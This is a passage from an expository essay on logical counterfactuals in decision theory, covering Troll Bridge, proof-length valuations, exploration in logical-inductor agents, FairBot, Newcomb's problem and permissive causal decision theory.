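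The obvious proof that crossing yields 10 is also spurious. It shows that the agent stays by running it, then derives the 10 from the false assumption that the agent crosses, which implies anything. Garrabrant's test is meant to discount this kind of proof, but here it is the one that gives the right answer.

### Graph surgery

Perhaps the example is too odd for intuition to guide us. Eisenstat replies by pointing to the backward inference from the crossing to the success of the search, an inference that surgery on a causal graph would remove.

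A causal graph of Troll Bridge would have arrows from the proof search to the crossing, from the crossing to the payoff, and from the consistency of PA to the payoff. Surgery deletes the arrow into the crossing, so the proof search and the consistency of PA keep their probabilities. Someone who is confident that PA is consistent then expects a payoff of 10 from crossing.

Logic does not specify which facts depend on which, so we have to add that ourselves. Putting the agent's action first and treating everything provable from it as depending on that action reproduces the proof-based agent, including its certainty of a bad outcome.

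Soares and Fallenstein tried instead to add "logical nodes" to a causal graph. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies, a node for the shared algorithm's output determines both players' moves, so cooperation gives the better result. If the opponent copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, the graph needs another node for the randomness. But they could not define in general how changing one algorithm's node should affect the rest of the graph. The change should clearly affect a program that imitates the algorithm, but it is much less clear how it should affect a program that is correlated with the algorithm but never refers to it, or a player who relies on an imperfect model of the agent.

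FairBot is hard to represent in such a causal graph because it responds to a proof about the agent, and more than one placement of "PA proves that I cooperate" is consistent with the code. If the statement goes above the agent's action, as part of what drives its search, surgery on the action cuts FairBot off from it and the agent defects. If the statement goes below the output of the agent's algorithm, FairBot's move varies with the agent's and the agent can cooperate.

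### Turning proof lengths into something like probabilities

Patrick LaVictoire tried to rescue the conjecture after talking with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell. In *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, he converts the two proof lengths into a number between 0 and 1. Let S be a set of axioms, and let d(φ) be the length of the shortest proof of φ from S, or infinity if there is none. The valuation of φ is

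ν(φ) = d(¬φ) / (d(¬φ) + d(φ)).

If φ takes 100 characters to prove and ¬φ takes 9,900, then ν(φ) is 0.99. If S is consistent, whatever it proves gets 1 and whatever it refutes gets 0. The valuation is meant for inconsistent axioms, such as a description of an agent plus the assumption that it does something it doesn't do. These axioms prove every statement, but some statements have shorter proofs than others. If the shortest proof of a contradiction has N characters, every valuation lies between 1/(N+2) and (N+1)/(N+2). LaVictoire thinks this may be an advantage. A mathematician can say a good deal about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because its proof is presumably very long, but hardly anything about what would follow if 1 + 1 were 3.

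If ν assigns probabilities, ν(φ and ψ) plus ν(φ and ¬ψ) should equal ν(φ). LaVictoire's valuation satisfies this approximately if φ, ψ or the negation of either has a proof much shorter than N. When that proof has m characters, the error is of order m/N. Without such a proof, the sum can differ greatly from ν(φ). Suppose a contradiction takes 600 characters to prove, φ takes 300, an unrelated sentence θ takes 200, and ψ is "φ and θ", which takes 500. If ¬φ and ¬ψ each take about 600, ν(φ) is 600/900, or 0.67. But ν(φ and ψ) is 600/1100, or 0.55, and ν(φ and ¬ψ) is at least 200/800, or 0.25, so their sum is at least 0.80. LaVictoire wasn't sure that sentences with these proof lengths exist.

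To handle Eisenstat's example, LaVictoire adds to PA the axioms that the agent crosses and that PA is consistent. The resulting theory is inconsistent, since PA proves that crossing implies □⊥. A few lines about U show that the agent gets 10. Showing that it gets 0 takes much longer, because it requires first proving Gödel's second theorem. The valuation of 10 is therefore close to 1 and that of 0 close to 0, unless he missed a shorter proof.

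This result depends mostly on the extra axiom. Without it, the valuation of 0 would be exactly 1, because PA plus the assumption of crossing proves that the agent gets 0 and is consistent if PA is. LaVictoire uses the axiom to hold the consistency of PA fixed, but the hope was that proof lengths would show which facts to hold fixed. A commenter noticed another weakness. Mathematicians usually reuse theorems they have proved as starting points. Adding a proved theorem to the axioms changes the valuation, even though it does not change what follows from them. If Gödel's second theorem is already an axiom, the contradiction is much easier to reach, and the advantage of 10 over 0 shrinks.

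### A second counterexample

LaVictoire then proposed a revised conjecture for agents and environments definable in provability logic. To judge an action, one assumes the agent takes it and adds a long series of axioms to PA, each asserting the consistency of the theory so far. Under the conjecture, the utilities with high valuations are the right ones. He offered this as a way for an observer to judge an agent's options and made no claim about how an agent that used it would behave. The discussion under his post includes a proof that the valuation cannot strongly favour two different utilities for the same action. The proofs of the two utilities would together give a contradiction, so at least one takes about N/2 characters or more. The valuation of that utility is at most about N/(N + N/2), or two thirds.

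Even so, the favoured utility can be wrong. Eisenstat takes an arithmetical sentence X that has no proof or refutation shorter than L characters, even in PA plus the assumption that PA is sound. Crossing gives a utility of 10 if X is true and 0 if it is false, and staying gives 5. The agent crosses if and only if it finds a proof shorter than L characters that crossing gives 10. It finds none, so it stays.

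Now assume that the agent crosses. Its search must have succeeded, so PA proves that crossing yields 10. PA is sound, so crossing does yield 10. This argument takes a few lines and does not involve X. A proof that crossing yields 0 would have to refute X, which should take at least about L characters. The valuation therefore strongly favours 10 even if X is false and the bridge is worthless.

Eisenstat aimed this example at a stronger version of the conjecture, which assumes that PA is sound rather than just consistent. But consistency is enough if a finite calculation can settle X. If X were false, PA would prove not-X, and a successful search would mean that PA also proved X, so PA would be inconsistent. LaVictoire later added a note that his own version fails too.

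One commenter at first saw nothing wrong with the answer 10, since this agent crosses only when there is a proof that the bridge is good. The commenter then noticed that this is the backward step that had defeated the original conjecture, but still preferred the revised conjecture. The commenter argued that some short inferences from actions back to mathematical facts seem necessary for an agent to take account of other programs, such as FairBot, that depend on the same facts.

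### Two other uses of proof length

*Counterfactual Induction* builds proof lengths into a version of logical induction, a method that sets probabilities for logical sentences the way a betting market sets prices. It starts with the length of the shortest disproof of φ under some assumptions, divided by the length of the shortest proof that the assumptions contradict themselves. If φ has a short disproof, this ratio is low. But if neither φ nor ¬φ helps to derive the contradiction, the ratio is near 1 for both. The paper therefore adjusts the denominator, treats the ratio as an upper limit on a sentence's value, and requires the values of φ and ¬φ to add up to 1.

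The result still isn't a probability distribution. If exactly one of four events must happen, the rules for combining values allow a value of one half for every statement that the event will be in a given group of one, two or three. The four statements about groups of three then have values that total 2, while any probability distribution gives them a total of 3. A trader who bet against all four at prices set by a probability distribution would gain 1 for certain. The basic ratio doesn't help at Eisenstat's bridge either. With a search limit of n, the disproof of "the agent gets 10" has a length of order log n, while a contradiction takes more than roughly n characters, so the statement gets a value near zero.

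In *An Approach to Logical Counterfactuals Inspired by the Demski Prior*, Garrabrant himself points out a more general problem: two proof systems can prove the same theorems with proofs of very different lengths. He suggests a procedure that doesn't use proof length. It starts with the assumption φ and draws sentences at random, with shorter sentences more likely. It keeps each sentence that is true of the natural numbers and consistent with everything kept so far. The probability of ψ given φ is the chance that the growing collection eventually implies ψ. If φ → ψ has a simple proof, the axioms it needs will probably enter the collection before anything that rules ψ out, though Garrabrant had not proved this. In Troll Bridge, much would depend on the order of the draws. If "PA is consistent" is drawn early enough, the procedure has to reject some later axiom that the argument for 0 needs.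 If those axioms are drawn first, it has to reject the consistency of PA.

### FairBot's proof is short too

The link that supports cooperation also has a proof whose length grows only with the logarithm of the search limits. Both limits appear in the proof because it has to describe both programs. Each search also needs the allowance that Critch's theorem makes for the length of the opponent's code, since an opponent with a larger limit generally has longer code, which makes proofs about it longer. Both limits must be large enough for the proof. If one program's limit is too small, that program defects. The other program then cannot prove that its opponent cooperates, so it defects too, however large its own limit.

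Two FairBots with a very large limit cooperate, but the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists Critch asked all got this wrong at first, as he had himself. Since neither program makes the first move, it seems that both searches should run to the limit and fail. The short proof is right here and intuition is wrong, which might make one doubt the intuition that crossing Eisenstat's bridge would yield 10. A long enough run would show the two FairBots cooperating, but the agent at the bridge stays, so running it does not show what crossing would have yielded.

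An agent that compares its options also needs to know what would happen if it defected against FairBot, and Garrabrant's test gives no answer to this. Because PA has a short proof that the agent cooperates, it also has short proofs of two statements: if the agent defects, then FairBot defects, and if the agent defects, then FairBot cooperates. Both statements are true only because the agent doesn't defect, and neither proof needs to be much shorter than the other. At the bridge, the test gives the wrong answer rather than none, because PA needs more than n characters to rule out crossing.

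Suppose an agent that can weigh risks keeps every link with a proof of at most t characters and cuts the rest. If t is large enough for the proofs in both problems, the agent gets 2 against FairBot but refuses to cross the bridge. If t is too small for either proof, the agent crosses, but it and FairBot both defect. A value of t between the two lengths would help only if FairBot's proof were the shorter one. Even then, FairBot's programmer could make that proof the longer one by adding thousands of irrelevant lines of code that a proof has to work through, without changing any of FairBot's moves.

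## Cutting links by acting at random

An agent could not tell good links from bad by the direction, subject or length of the proofs behind them. But it can cut a link without inspecting any proof by choosing its action with a private coin flip, because the flip carries no information about an opponent's move or about arithmetic. Agents that learn from experience already act at random sometimes, to test their beliefs about actions they would otherwise never take.

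### Beliefs that no experience tests

These agents get their beliefs from a logical inductor, an algorithm introduced in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016). It assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language such as that of PA, including sentences about long computations and about its own probabilities, and refines these probabilities over time. It works like a market in which each sentence φ has a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 on day n, and a share in φ pays 1 if φ is true. Programs called traders buy and sell these shares while a theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved sentences. The algorithm sets prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

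Two consequences of this condition matter for decisions. First, if one in ten sentences in a series is true and the series looks random to every efficient program, the sentences' prices settle near 0.1, because a trader could make money from any other price. Second, the inductor's estimates of its own current probabilities become accurate.

An agent Aₙ uses the prices Pₙ to decide problem n in a long series of similar problems. Garrabrant found that such an agent can fail the five-and-ten problem forever. Suppose the agent takes the bill with the higher conditional expectation, and one trader starts with most of the money in the market. The trader uses this money to hold the expected payoff of the five at 5 and that of the ten at 0, so the agent takes the five. The trader's bets about the five were correct, and the market cancels its bets about the ten because they were conditional on the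 agent taking the ten. The trader therefore loses nothing and can do the same in the next round.

A proof could correct the error in this example. "If the agent takes the ten, it gets 10" follows easily from the payoff program, so an inductor that gives probability 1 to whatever the theorem prover has proved would ignore the rich trader. But the problem remains wherever the agent has to learn an action's result from experience. A commenter on *What Would I Do?*, a post about how simple algorithms predict themselves, points out that the universe could be set up to reward you for diving into a sewer, and you would never find out because you wouldn't dive into one voluntarily. People rely on the world having simple rules. An inductor that cannot assume this has to tolerate some real failures in order to have accurate beliefs.

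The usual remedy is exploration, which means taking every action occasionally whatever the agent expects from it. *Troll Bridge* presents this as the last step in a chain that begins with the chicken rule. An agent can take an action

- when it proves that it won't take it,
- when it gives the action probability zero,
- when it gives the action a probability below some small number ε, or
- at random, with probability ε.

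The first two rules are threats that the agent never has to carry out if PA is sound. The last two make it take bad actions in some rounds.

The agent can produce the randomness from its own beliefs. Let S be a sentence equivalent to "today's price of S is below ε", and suppose the agent explores whenever S is true. If the price stayed above ε, S would be false and traders would profit by selling it. If the price stayed below ε, S would be true and they would profit by buying it. The price therefore stays close to ε, S is true in about a fraction ε of the rounds, and no efficient program can predict which rounds those will be.

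Exploration carries a risk that doesn't appear in the five-and-ten problem. *Musings on Exploration*, a self-described polemical post, objects that an agent that never stops exploring is certain to fall into any irreversible trap it can reach. A commenter replied that simpler agents do most of the exploring. An agent with a brain of size 10^1000 can simulate one with a brain of size 10^999 in the five-and-ten problem and learn from what the smaller one does. Each agent then has only a small chance of ruining itself, although the series of agents still contains infinitely many explorations.

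*Musings on Exploration* favours an agent that tries an action only if it expects the information to be worth the risk. Its model is AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment. But AIXI can also get stuck. If it starts with a strong belief that it will go to hell unless it performs one particular sequence of actions, it will perform that sequence forever and never test the belief.

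### Two ways to learn from exploration

Researchers have defined two decision procedures on top of a logical inductor, one modelled on EDT and the other on CDT. Both explore as above. In the remaining rounds, LIEDT scores an action a by

Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = a),

the utility the inductor expects given that the agent takes a. LICDT scores it by

Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = a and the agent is exploring).

Both scores are always defined, because exploration keeps the probability of every action above zero, but the score for the less probable action is less reliable. The inductor calculates a conditional expectation by dividing by the probability of the condition, so an error of 0.001 becomes an error of 0.1 when that probability is 0.01.

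LICDT treats its exploration rounds like a randomised medical trial. If doctors choose who gets a drug, the treated patients may be sicker than the others, whereas assigning it by coin flip makes the drug the only difference between the groups. LICDT likewise ignores the rounds in which its own reasoning picked the action, because whatever shaped that reasoning may also affect the payoff.

The two procedures can disagree only about actions that the agent takes deliberately. If it takes an action *a* only while exploring, "the agent takes action *a*" and "the agent explores and takes action *a*" describe the same rounds.

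### A troll that punishes exploration

A coin flip has nothing to do with whether crossing is a good idea, so the troll counts it as a bad reason. The exploring version of the problem in *Troll Bridge* therefore adds exploratory crossings to the ones the troll punishes. The payoffs are still 10, −10 and 0. The agent plays repeatedly, and its distribution P again respects logic:

```
def A():
    with probability ε:      flip a coin to cross or stay
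    if P(cross) = 0:         return cross
    if P(stay) = 0:          return stay
    return the action with the higher expected utility
           (choose at random if they are equal)
```

The troll acts if the agent crosses while exploring, or if it crosses and PA is inconsistent. Let C be "the agent crosses in this round" and B be "C → U() = −10". Reason in PA:

1. Suppose □B.
2. Suppose also C.
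3. If P gives both actions a probability above zero, the agent expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. So it did not cross on the last line.
4. It crossed because it was exploring or because P(cross) = 0.
5. If it was exploring, the troll blows up the bridge. If P(cross) = 0, PA is inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge as well.
6. So □B → B.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves B. Line 5 uses the earlier assumption that P gives probability zero only to what PA refutes. PA contains no information about the coin, so unless PA is inconsistent, it cannot refute the possibility that the agent explores and crosses.

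The agent then stays whenever it isn't exploring. With ε = 0.01, it crosses by chance in one round out of 200 and loses an average of 0.05 per round. If it instead crossed whenever it wasn't exploring, it would gain an average of 9.85 per round.

LICDT reaches the same result without any proof. It judges crossing only by its exploratory crossings, which all end in an explosion, so it expects −10 and stays. LIEDT also counts its deliberate crossings. If it has usually crossed, the average over all its crossings is about 9.9, and it has good reason to keep crossing. If it has usually stayed, its only crossings were exploratory and it expects −10. On the evidence alone, LIEDT can settle into either crossing or staying, like the simple reinforcement learner described earlier.

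### Does the proof stop a learner that has been crossing safely?

Demski claims in *Troll Bridge* that LIEDT, which he calls LIDT there, eventually stops crossing. It may cross for a long time, collecting 10 in almost every round and apparently learning that the bridge is safe, until it finds the Löbian proof. Demski finds this more frustrating than his other examples. He omits the proof, which he says is more complicated than the one for an agent that respects all of logic.

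He had sketched an argument for a related agent in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). He credits the ideas mainly to Eisenstat and warns that he has not checked the details. In this version, the agent gets 5 for staying, 10 for crossing safely and 0 if the troll blows up the bridge, which the troll does only when the agent crosses because it is exploring. Suppose that by the time the agent chooses in round n, the theorem prover has proved that crossing in that round yields 0. If n is large enough for the inductor's prices to agree closely with proofs of this kind, the agent will cross only if it is exploring, so crossing does yield 0. For all sufficiently large n, a proof that crossing yields 0 therefore implies that it does, and a form of Löb's theorem completes the argument. The inductor can find out whether n is large enough by checking how closely its prices agree with its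 proofs.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Robust Cooperation*, replied that he didn't believe the argument but hadn't thought about it too carefully. He was suspicious of the phrase "sufficiently large" and of the use of Löb's theorem. As a test, he asked what happens in a market where a trader with 90% of the initial money really wants the agent to cross and tries to make it do so.

Suppose the trader succeeds and the agent crosses without exploring. The troll does nothing, the agent gets 10, and the trader's bets on a safe crossing pay off. If the theorem prover had already proved that this crossing would end in an explosion, that theorem would be false. A sound theory therefore contains no such proof for any round in which the trader succeeds. For the Löbian argument to work, PA must prove that a proof of the explosion would defeat the trader in time.

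Demski answered that it would, at least if the inductor's belief jumps to 100% as soon as the theorem prover proves something. A trader that had bet on a safe crossing would then lose everything. Other logical inductors come to believe proved sentences quickly but not immediately. Demski said he would be surprised if the result differed much for them, but he could see how the delay might block the proof, and he agreed that the argument needed a more thorough check. The claim that a learner would disregard a long record of safe crossings therefore has much weaker support than the result proved for an agent that respects all of logic.

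### Is this troll unfair?

*Musings on Exploration* argues that the exploring version of Troll Bridge proves little, because someone could design a similar troll for almost any learner. Some learners deliberately overestimate actions they have rarely tried. Others add a bonus to an action's score for the information it would yield, and a troll could blow up the bridge whenever the bonus for crossing exceeded some threshold. Even a person might never learn to cross if the troll blew up the bridge whenever she thought, "I feel like doing something unusual and seeing what happens." Randomised trials are a basic tool for learning what causes what, and according to the post, there is no reason to demand good results from an agent in an environment that sabotages such trials.

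The post's one possible exception was Thompson sampling, in which a learner picks a hypothesis at random, choosing likelier ones more often, and takes the action that would be best if it were true. A commenter objected that this also randomises. The post's author replied that a Thompson sampler has no separate exploration step for the troll to detect, but conceded that a troll could blow up the bridge whenever crossing was not the sampler's highest-ranked action.

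The complaint is a convincing defence of LICDT, whose data about the bridge consist of explosions. It is a less convincing defence of the agent in the Löbian proof, which refuses to cross because of what it has proved about itself. That agent would refuse even if it had a thousand safe deliberate crossings on record and the troll would not interfere with the next one, so a shortage of good experiments does not explain its failure.

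*Musings on Exploration* predicts that a maturing agent would remove its exploration step anyway. A commenter doubted this, because an agent that recognised the benefits of exploration would want to keep it. The commenter thought it somewhat plausible that an agent could rely on the chicken rule in general and still decide, for sensible reasons, not to use it at the troll's bridge, but nobody in the discussion said how to build such an agent.

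### Two copies with separate coins

Random action also fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though no one there punishes it. Suppose two copies of an agent play repeatedly. Each explores with probability 0.01, independently of the other, and picks either move equally often when it does. If both normally cooperate, each faces an opponent that cooperates 99.5% of the time. If both normally defect, the opponent cooperates 0.5% of the time. The expected payoffs of the agent's two moves are then these:

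| Usual move of both copies | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.995 × 2 = 1.99 | 0.995 × 3 + 0.005 × 1 = 2.99 |
| Defect | 0.005 × 2 = 0.01 | 0.005 × 3 + 0.995 × 1 = 1.01 |

Defecting looks better by exactly 1 in both rows. If the copies start out cooperating, each occasionally defects by chance, gets 3 almost every time it does, and learns to defect deliberately. Once both have learned this, the average payoff falls from about 2 to about 1. Each copy still gets almost nothing when it cooperates by chance, so it keeps defecting.

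LICDT is supposed to ignore the correlation between the copies, so its defection is expected. LIEDT is supposed to use the correlation, and it would if it didn't know its own habits. Suppose it thought it equally likely that both copies normally cooperate and that both normally defect. Its own cooperation would then be strong evidence that both normally cooperate. It would expect 1.98 from cooperating and 1.02 from defecting, so it would cooperate. But a logical inductor learns how its agent usually behaves. Once LIEDT knows its habit, a departure from that habit is evidence only that its own coin triggered the departure, and the other copy has a different coin. The tickle defence works the same way, since a smoker who already knows about her urge learns nothing more from her choice.

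The result changes if the copies share their random bits. They then explore in the same rounds and make the same move, so cooperating by chance earns 2 and defecting by chance earns 1. Both procedures therefore learn to cooperate. Suppose instead that the bits match in only a fraction s of one copy's exploration rounds, and that the other copy makes its usual move in the rest. If both normally cooperate, exploratory cooperation earns 2 and exploratory defection earns an average of s + 3(1 − s) = 3 − 2s. If both normally defect, exploratory cooperation earns an average of 2s and exploratory defection earns 1. In both cases, cooperation looks better only if s is above one half.

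Exact copies that run the same inductor and use the same self-referential sentence to decide when to explore automatically share their exploration bits. Two programs written by different people have no reason to share them, and FairBot was meant for such pairs. If a physical coin can make the agent defect, nobody can prove that the agent cooperates, so FairBot defects in every round, including the 99% in which the agent isn't exploring. If the agent explores pseudorandomly, its move follows from its code, but a proof will usually have to trace the inductor's whole calculation, so a FairBot with a modest search limit won't find it.

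### Newcomb's problem with a predictor no better than the agent

In Newcomb's problem, an open box always contains a small prize, and a predictor fills a closed box if it expects the agent to leave the open one. Slepnev's proof-based agent one-boxed, which means it took only the closed box instead of taking both (two-boxing).

In this version, the predictor uses the agent's own logical inductor. It puts 10p in the closed box, where p = Pₙ(the agent one-boxes), and the open box contains 1. An agent that reliably one-boxed would get 10, and one that reliably two-boxed would get 1. LIEDT still converges to two-boxing in the rounds where it isn't exploring.

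The proof relies on the inductor's knowledge of its own probabilities. The agent can look up p before it acts, and p is the same whichever action it takes. Because the agent explores, it tries both actions often enough for its conditional expectations to become accurate. These approach 10p for one-boxing and 10p + 1 for two-boxing, so two-boxing eventually scores higher. With the exploration rate of the previous example, an agent that usually one-boxes gets 9.95 from the closed box and finds that taking both boxes yields 10.95. Once it has learned to take both, p falls to 0.005 and the closed box contains 0.05.

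An evidential agent is usually expected to one-box, because its choice is evidence about the prediction. But LIEDT already knows the prediction, so its choice adds no evidence. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues prove a related result for reinforcement learners that estimate the value of each action. These learners can converge only to a ratifiable policy, meaning one that chooses only actions that are optimal given that the agent follows it. One-boxing is not ratifiable here, because if the agent is known to one-box, the closed box is nearly full and taking both boxes would pay more.

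Acting at random cuts the link between action and prediction only if the predictor can't foresee the random outcome. If the predictor foresees the agent's exact action, including the results of any coin flips, the closed box is full even when the agent one-boxes by chance. One-boxing then always earns 10 and two-boxing always earns 1, so LIEDT and LICDT both one-box.

For the same reason, LICDT can make the mistake that CDT was supposed to avoid. In the blackmail case, where the researcher predicts the agent perfectly, whenever the agent receives the demand and acts at random, there is a scandal if it refuses and none if it pays. LICDT concludes from these trials that paying leads to a better outcome than refusing, so it pays.

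The exploration rule can make an agent lose the prize even when it is willing to one-box. Suppose the agent can see into both boxes, and a perfect predictor fills the large one only if the agent would take it alone on seeing it full. An agent that sees a full box can infer that it is about to one-box, so its probability of one-boxing should approach 1 as it gains experience. But if it explores by the third rule in the chain from *Troll Bridge*, it two-boxes whenever its probability of two-boxing falls below ε. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty. The agent therefore sees a full box only finitely many times, and the box is empty in every round after that.

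### When the two procedures agree

In all these games, LIEDT behaves much more like LICDT than their names suggest, for three reasons. First, the inductor's predictions already account for the agent's policy, so the agent's choice gives no further evidence about anything the policy predicts. Second, LICDT learns by experiment what its actions cause, so it treats a predictor that foresees the experiment as affected by its action. Third, an action in these games has the same result whether the agent takes it deliberately or by chance.

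In the simplest case, where the payoff depends only on the action and no two actions have the same payoff, LIEDT and LICDT provably converge to the same behaviour. If the payoff also depends continuously on the probabilities that the agent's own inductor assigns to its actions, there is only a conjecture that any behaviour one procedure can converge to is also possible for the other, given a suitable inductor. Even if the conjecture is true, a particular pair of agents might converge to different behaviours or not converge at all.

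Troll Bridge violates the third condition because a deliberate crossing yields 10 and an exploratory one yields −10. For an agent that usually crosses, LIEDT therefore gives crossing a score of about 9.9, while LICDT gives it −10. Excluding all such environments as unfair would make the two procedures agree more often, but it would exclude Troll Bridge by definition.

### Links worth keeping

*Predictable Exploration* argues that the common fault is that exploration shows an agent what happens when it acts unpredictably, while the agent often needs to know what would happen if it acted predictably. The obvious correction is to explore on a schedule that others can foresee. But if the agent's own inductor can foresee it too, its expectations about all other actions may again be undefined or untested. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, announcing a round of unconditional cooperation would also give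 the opponent a reason to defect, so the agent would learn that cooperation leads to a poor outcome.

A commenter on that post describes the chicken rule and exploration as ways of systematically cutting logical links. The agent tries to escape anything that predicts it too well, and if a fact still correlates with its action, it treats the fact as something it causes. Cutting links is sometimes useful. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, a player whom the opponent can predict will lose. But the same procedure also cuts the short, abstract reasoning by which others could predict the agent. The commenter gives two examples of where such reasoning would help, a partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the troll. The partner needs it to rely on the agent's cooperation, and the troll needs it to see that the agent is crossing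 for a good reason. If the agent acts at random, the partner can no longer rely on its cooperation, and the troll has a reason to blow up the bridge.

Exploring less often does not solve either problem. An agent can let its exploration rate fall towards zero while still exploring infinitely often, which reduces its losses from explosions and accidental defections. But LICDT still judges the bridge only by exploratory crossings, and the Löbian proof works for any rate above zero. When copies explore using separate coins, defecting still earns exactly 1 more than cooperating at every rate.

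## Counterfactuals that proofs do not dictate

Exploration changes an agent's actions to improve its expectations. An agent could instead keep choosing the action with the highest expectation but form its expectations differently. At the bridge, the probabilistic agent doesn't cross because it goes directly from the theorem "if I cross, I get −10" to expecting −10 from crossing. If such theorems did not determine what the agent expects would happen, it could accept the theorem and still cross.

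Eisenstat offered Troll Bridge as an argument for this separation. Demski recalls in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that he resisted for a long time because he wanted to know which counterfactuals are correct and doubted that anyone could tell him. He gradually realised that Eisenstat's position didn't depend on answering that question.

### Coherence rules instead of correct answers

The subjective theory of counterfactuals is modeled on probability theory. The axioms of probability do not determine how likely it is to rain tomorrow. They require only that someone who gives rain a probability of 70% gives its absence 30%. On the subjective theory, many different beliefs about what would happen can likewise be rational, and the task is to find the few rules that separate coherent beliefs from incoherent ones.

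Demski calls the most tolerant version permissive causal decision theory. ("Causal" here covers any theory that scores actions by their counterfactual expectations, whether or not these follow physical causes.) The theory adds a new kind of sentence to the agent's language, cf(Y | X), which means "if X were true, Y would be true". It does not define this in terms of other sentences, and it has one basic axiom:

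If cf(Y | X) and X, then Y.

The axiom therefore requires a counterfactual to be correct only if the agent takes the action it describes. An agent that believes crossing would yield 10 can test that belief by crossing. Further axioms are allowed only if they leave two-boxing in Newcomb's problem permissible.

A permissive agent always takes the action with the highest counterfactual expectation. It has no chicken rule and doesn't explore at random. It experiments only when it expects the information to be worth the utility it gives up.

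Now put this agent at the bridge. Let cf(a) be the utility it believes it would get from action *a*, and let the troll act if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. As before, B is "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". Reason in PA:

1. Suppose □B.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. PA refutes "the agent crosses and does not get −10", so the agent's conditional expectation for crossing is −10.
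4. The agent crossed, so cf(cross) is greater than cf(stay).

An agent that chose by its conditional expectation could not have crossed after line 3 unless PA were inconsistent, and the original proof used that inconsistency to trigger the troll. The permissive agent chooses by a different number, so its crossing does not imply that PA is inconsistent. The argument therefore does not show that the bridge explodes, PA does not prove □B → B, and Löb's theorem does not apply.

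The axiom still has some effect in this hypothetical case. Given B, the sentences "I cross" and "crossing would pay 10" cannot both be true, so an agent that respects logic gives them probabilities that add up to at most 1. If the agent considers only payoffs of 10 and −10, crossing can look better than staying only if the agent gives itself a less than 50% chance of crossing. That belief is odd for an agent about to cross, but it isn't contradictory. Demski leaves open which further axioms would bring the failure back.

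### Two hypotheses about the same boxes

This freedom is a disadvantage for the permissive theory in Newcomb's problem. In Demski's example, the open box holds $1, and a perfect predictor puts $10 in the closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box. The agent plays repeatedly, and two hypotheses compete as traders in its logical inductor. Let p be the inductor's probability of one-boxing.

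| Hypothesis | One-boxing would pay | Two-boxing would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | 10p | 10p + 1 |
| Logical | 10 | 1 |

Under the physical hypothesis, the choice cannot change what is in the closed box, so taking the open box as well adds 1 to the payoff. Under the logical hypothesis, the contents vary with the choice. Both hypotheses satisfy the permissive axiom. Suppose the physical trader starts with most of the money.

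The agent then normally two-boxes, as the inductor predicts. With p near 0, both hypotheses assign two-boxing a value of 1, which is what the agent gets. They differ only in the value they assign to one-boxing, which doesn't happen.

The agent seems to have more to learn when it hesitates because the information from one-boxing might be worth a dollar. If p is one half, the physical hypothesis values one-boxing at 5 and two-boxing at 6, while the logical hypothesis values them at 10 and 1. The logical hypothesis will be right about whichever action the agent takes, so the physical trader will probably lose its money.

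The physical trader need not lose any money to the logical trader. The market trades shares in both counterfactuals, but the agent's choice tests only one of them. Nothing proves or refutes the other, so a share in it is worth whatever it later sells for. Suppose the logical trader buys a share in the payoff of one-boxing at 5 and sells a share in the payoff of two-boxing at 6. If the agent one-boxes, it gets 10, and the logical trader gains 5 on the first share. But the physical trader, which still dominates the price, now knows that the closed box was full and concludes that two-boxing would have paid 11. The price of the second share rises to 11, so the logical trader is down 5 on it, which cancels the gain on the first.

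| | Agent one-boxes | Agent two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Share in one-boxing, bought at 5 | now 10, gain of 5 | now 0, loss of 5 |
| Share in two-boxing, sold at 6 | now 11, loss of 5 | now 1, gain of 5 |

The logical trader breaks even either way, and trading just one of the shares doesn't help. A share in one-boxing costs 10p and ends up worth 10 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It is therefore a fair bet on the agent's action, which the inductor already predicts about as well as any efficient trader can.

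Demski did not prove that every logical trader must fail. A commenter suggested that the price of the untested share might not change, which would let the logical trader keep its gain on the tested share. Demski said he would welcome that result but expected the price to change, because on the physical hypothesis the agent's choice reveals what was in the box.

Eisenstat at one point defended the agent's stubbornness. The agent one-boxes only to gain information, so it might suspect that the predictor rewards experiments and would leave the box empty for an agent that one-boxed for the money. No experiment could refute that suspicion. Demski agrees that the agent couldn't learn in such a world, but he doesn't think this justifies a learning rule that protects the physical hypothesis from refutation in the ordinary problem. An agent should be able to learn an action's payoff by taking that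 action, for example by taking a ten-dollar bill and finding that it is worth ten dollars.

The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy has the same structure. Here p is the probability that the agent, and therefore its copy, cooperates. Under the physical hypothesis, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1. Under the logical hypothesis, they are worth 2 and 1. If p is one half, the logical trader buys shares in cooperation at 1 and sells shares in defection at 2. The shares move to 2 and 3 if both copies cooperate, and to 0 and 1 if both defect, so the trader again breaks even either way. The agent could cooperate a hundred times as an experiment, receive 2 each time, and still believe that it would have received 3 by defecting. A theory that permits crossing the bridge for this reason also permits defecting against a copy forever.

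### A bet that the agent sells back at a loss

Demski wants a further rule that would exclude this agent, namely that counterfactual and conditional expectations must agree. He argues for it with a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts one at a time but that together guarantee it a loss.

*Dutch-Booking CDT* (Demski 2019) starts from a problem called Death in Damascus. A man can stay in Damascus or run, and Death, who has predicted his choice, will be waiting wherever he goes. A CDT agent in his place takes each option with probability one half. It holds Death's location fixed, so it gives itself a 50% chance of escaping. As part of the choice, a bookie offers a side bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if the agent survives, and the agent accepts because it expects a profit of 0.5. Once it has acted, it returns to its ordinary beliefs and expects to die. It therefore accepts 0.5 in exchange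 for a promise to pay 3 if it survives. The payouts cancel out, and the agent has lost 0.5. It can foresee all this, but the bookie will make the second offer whether or not it takes the first bet, so the first bet still looks profitable.

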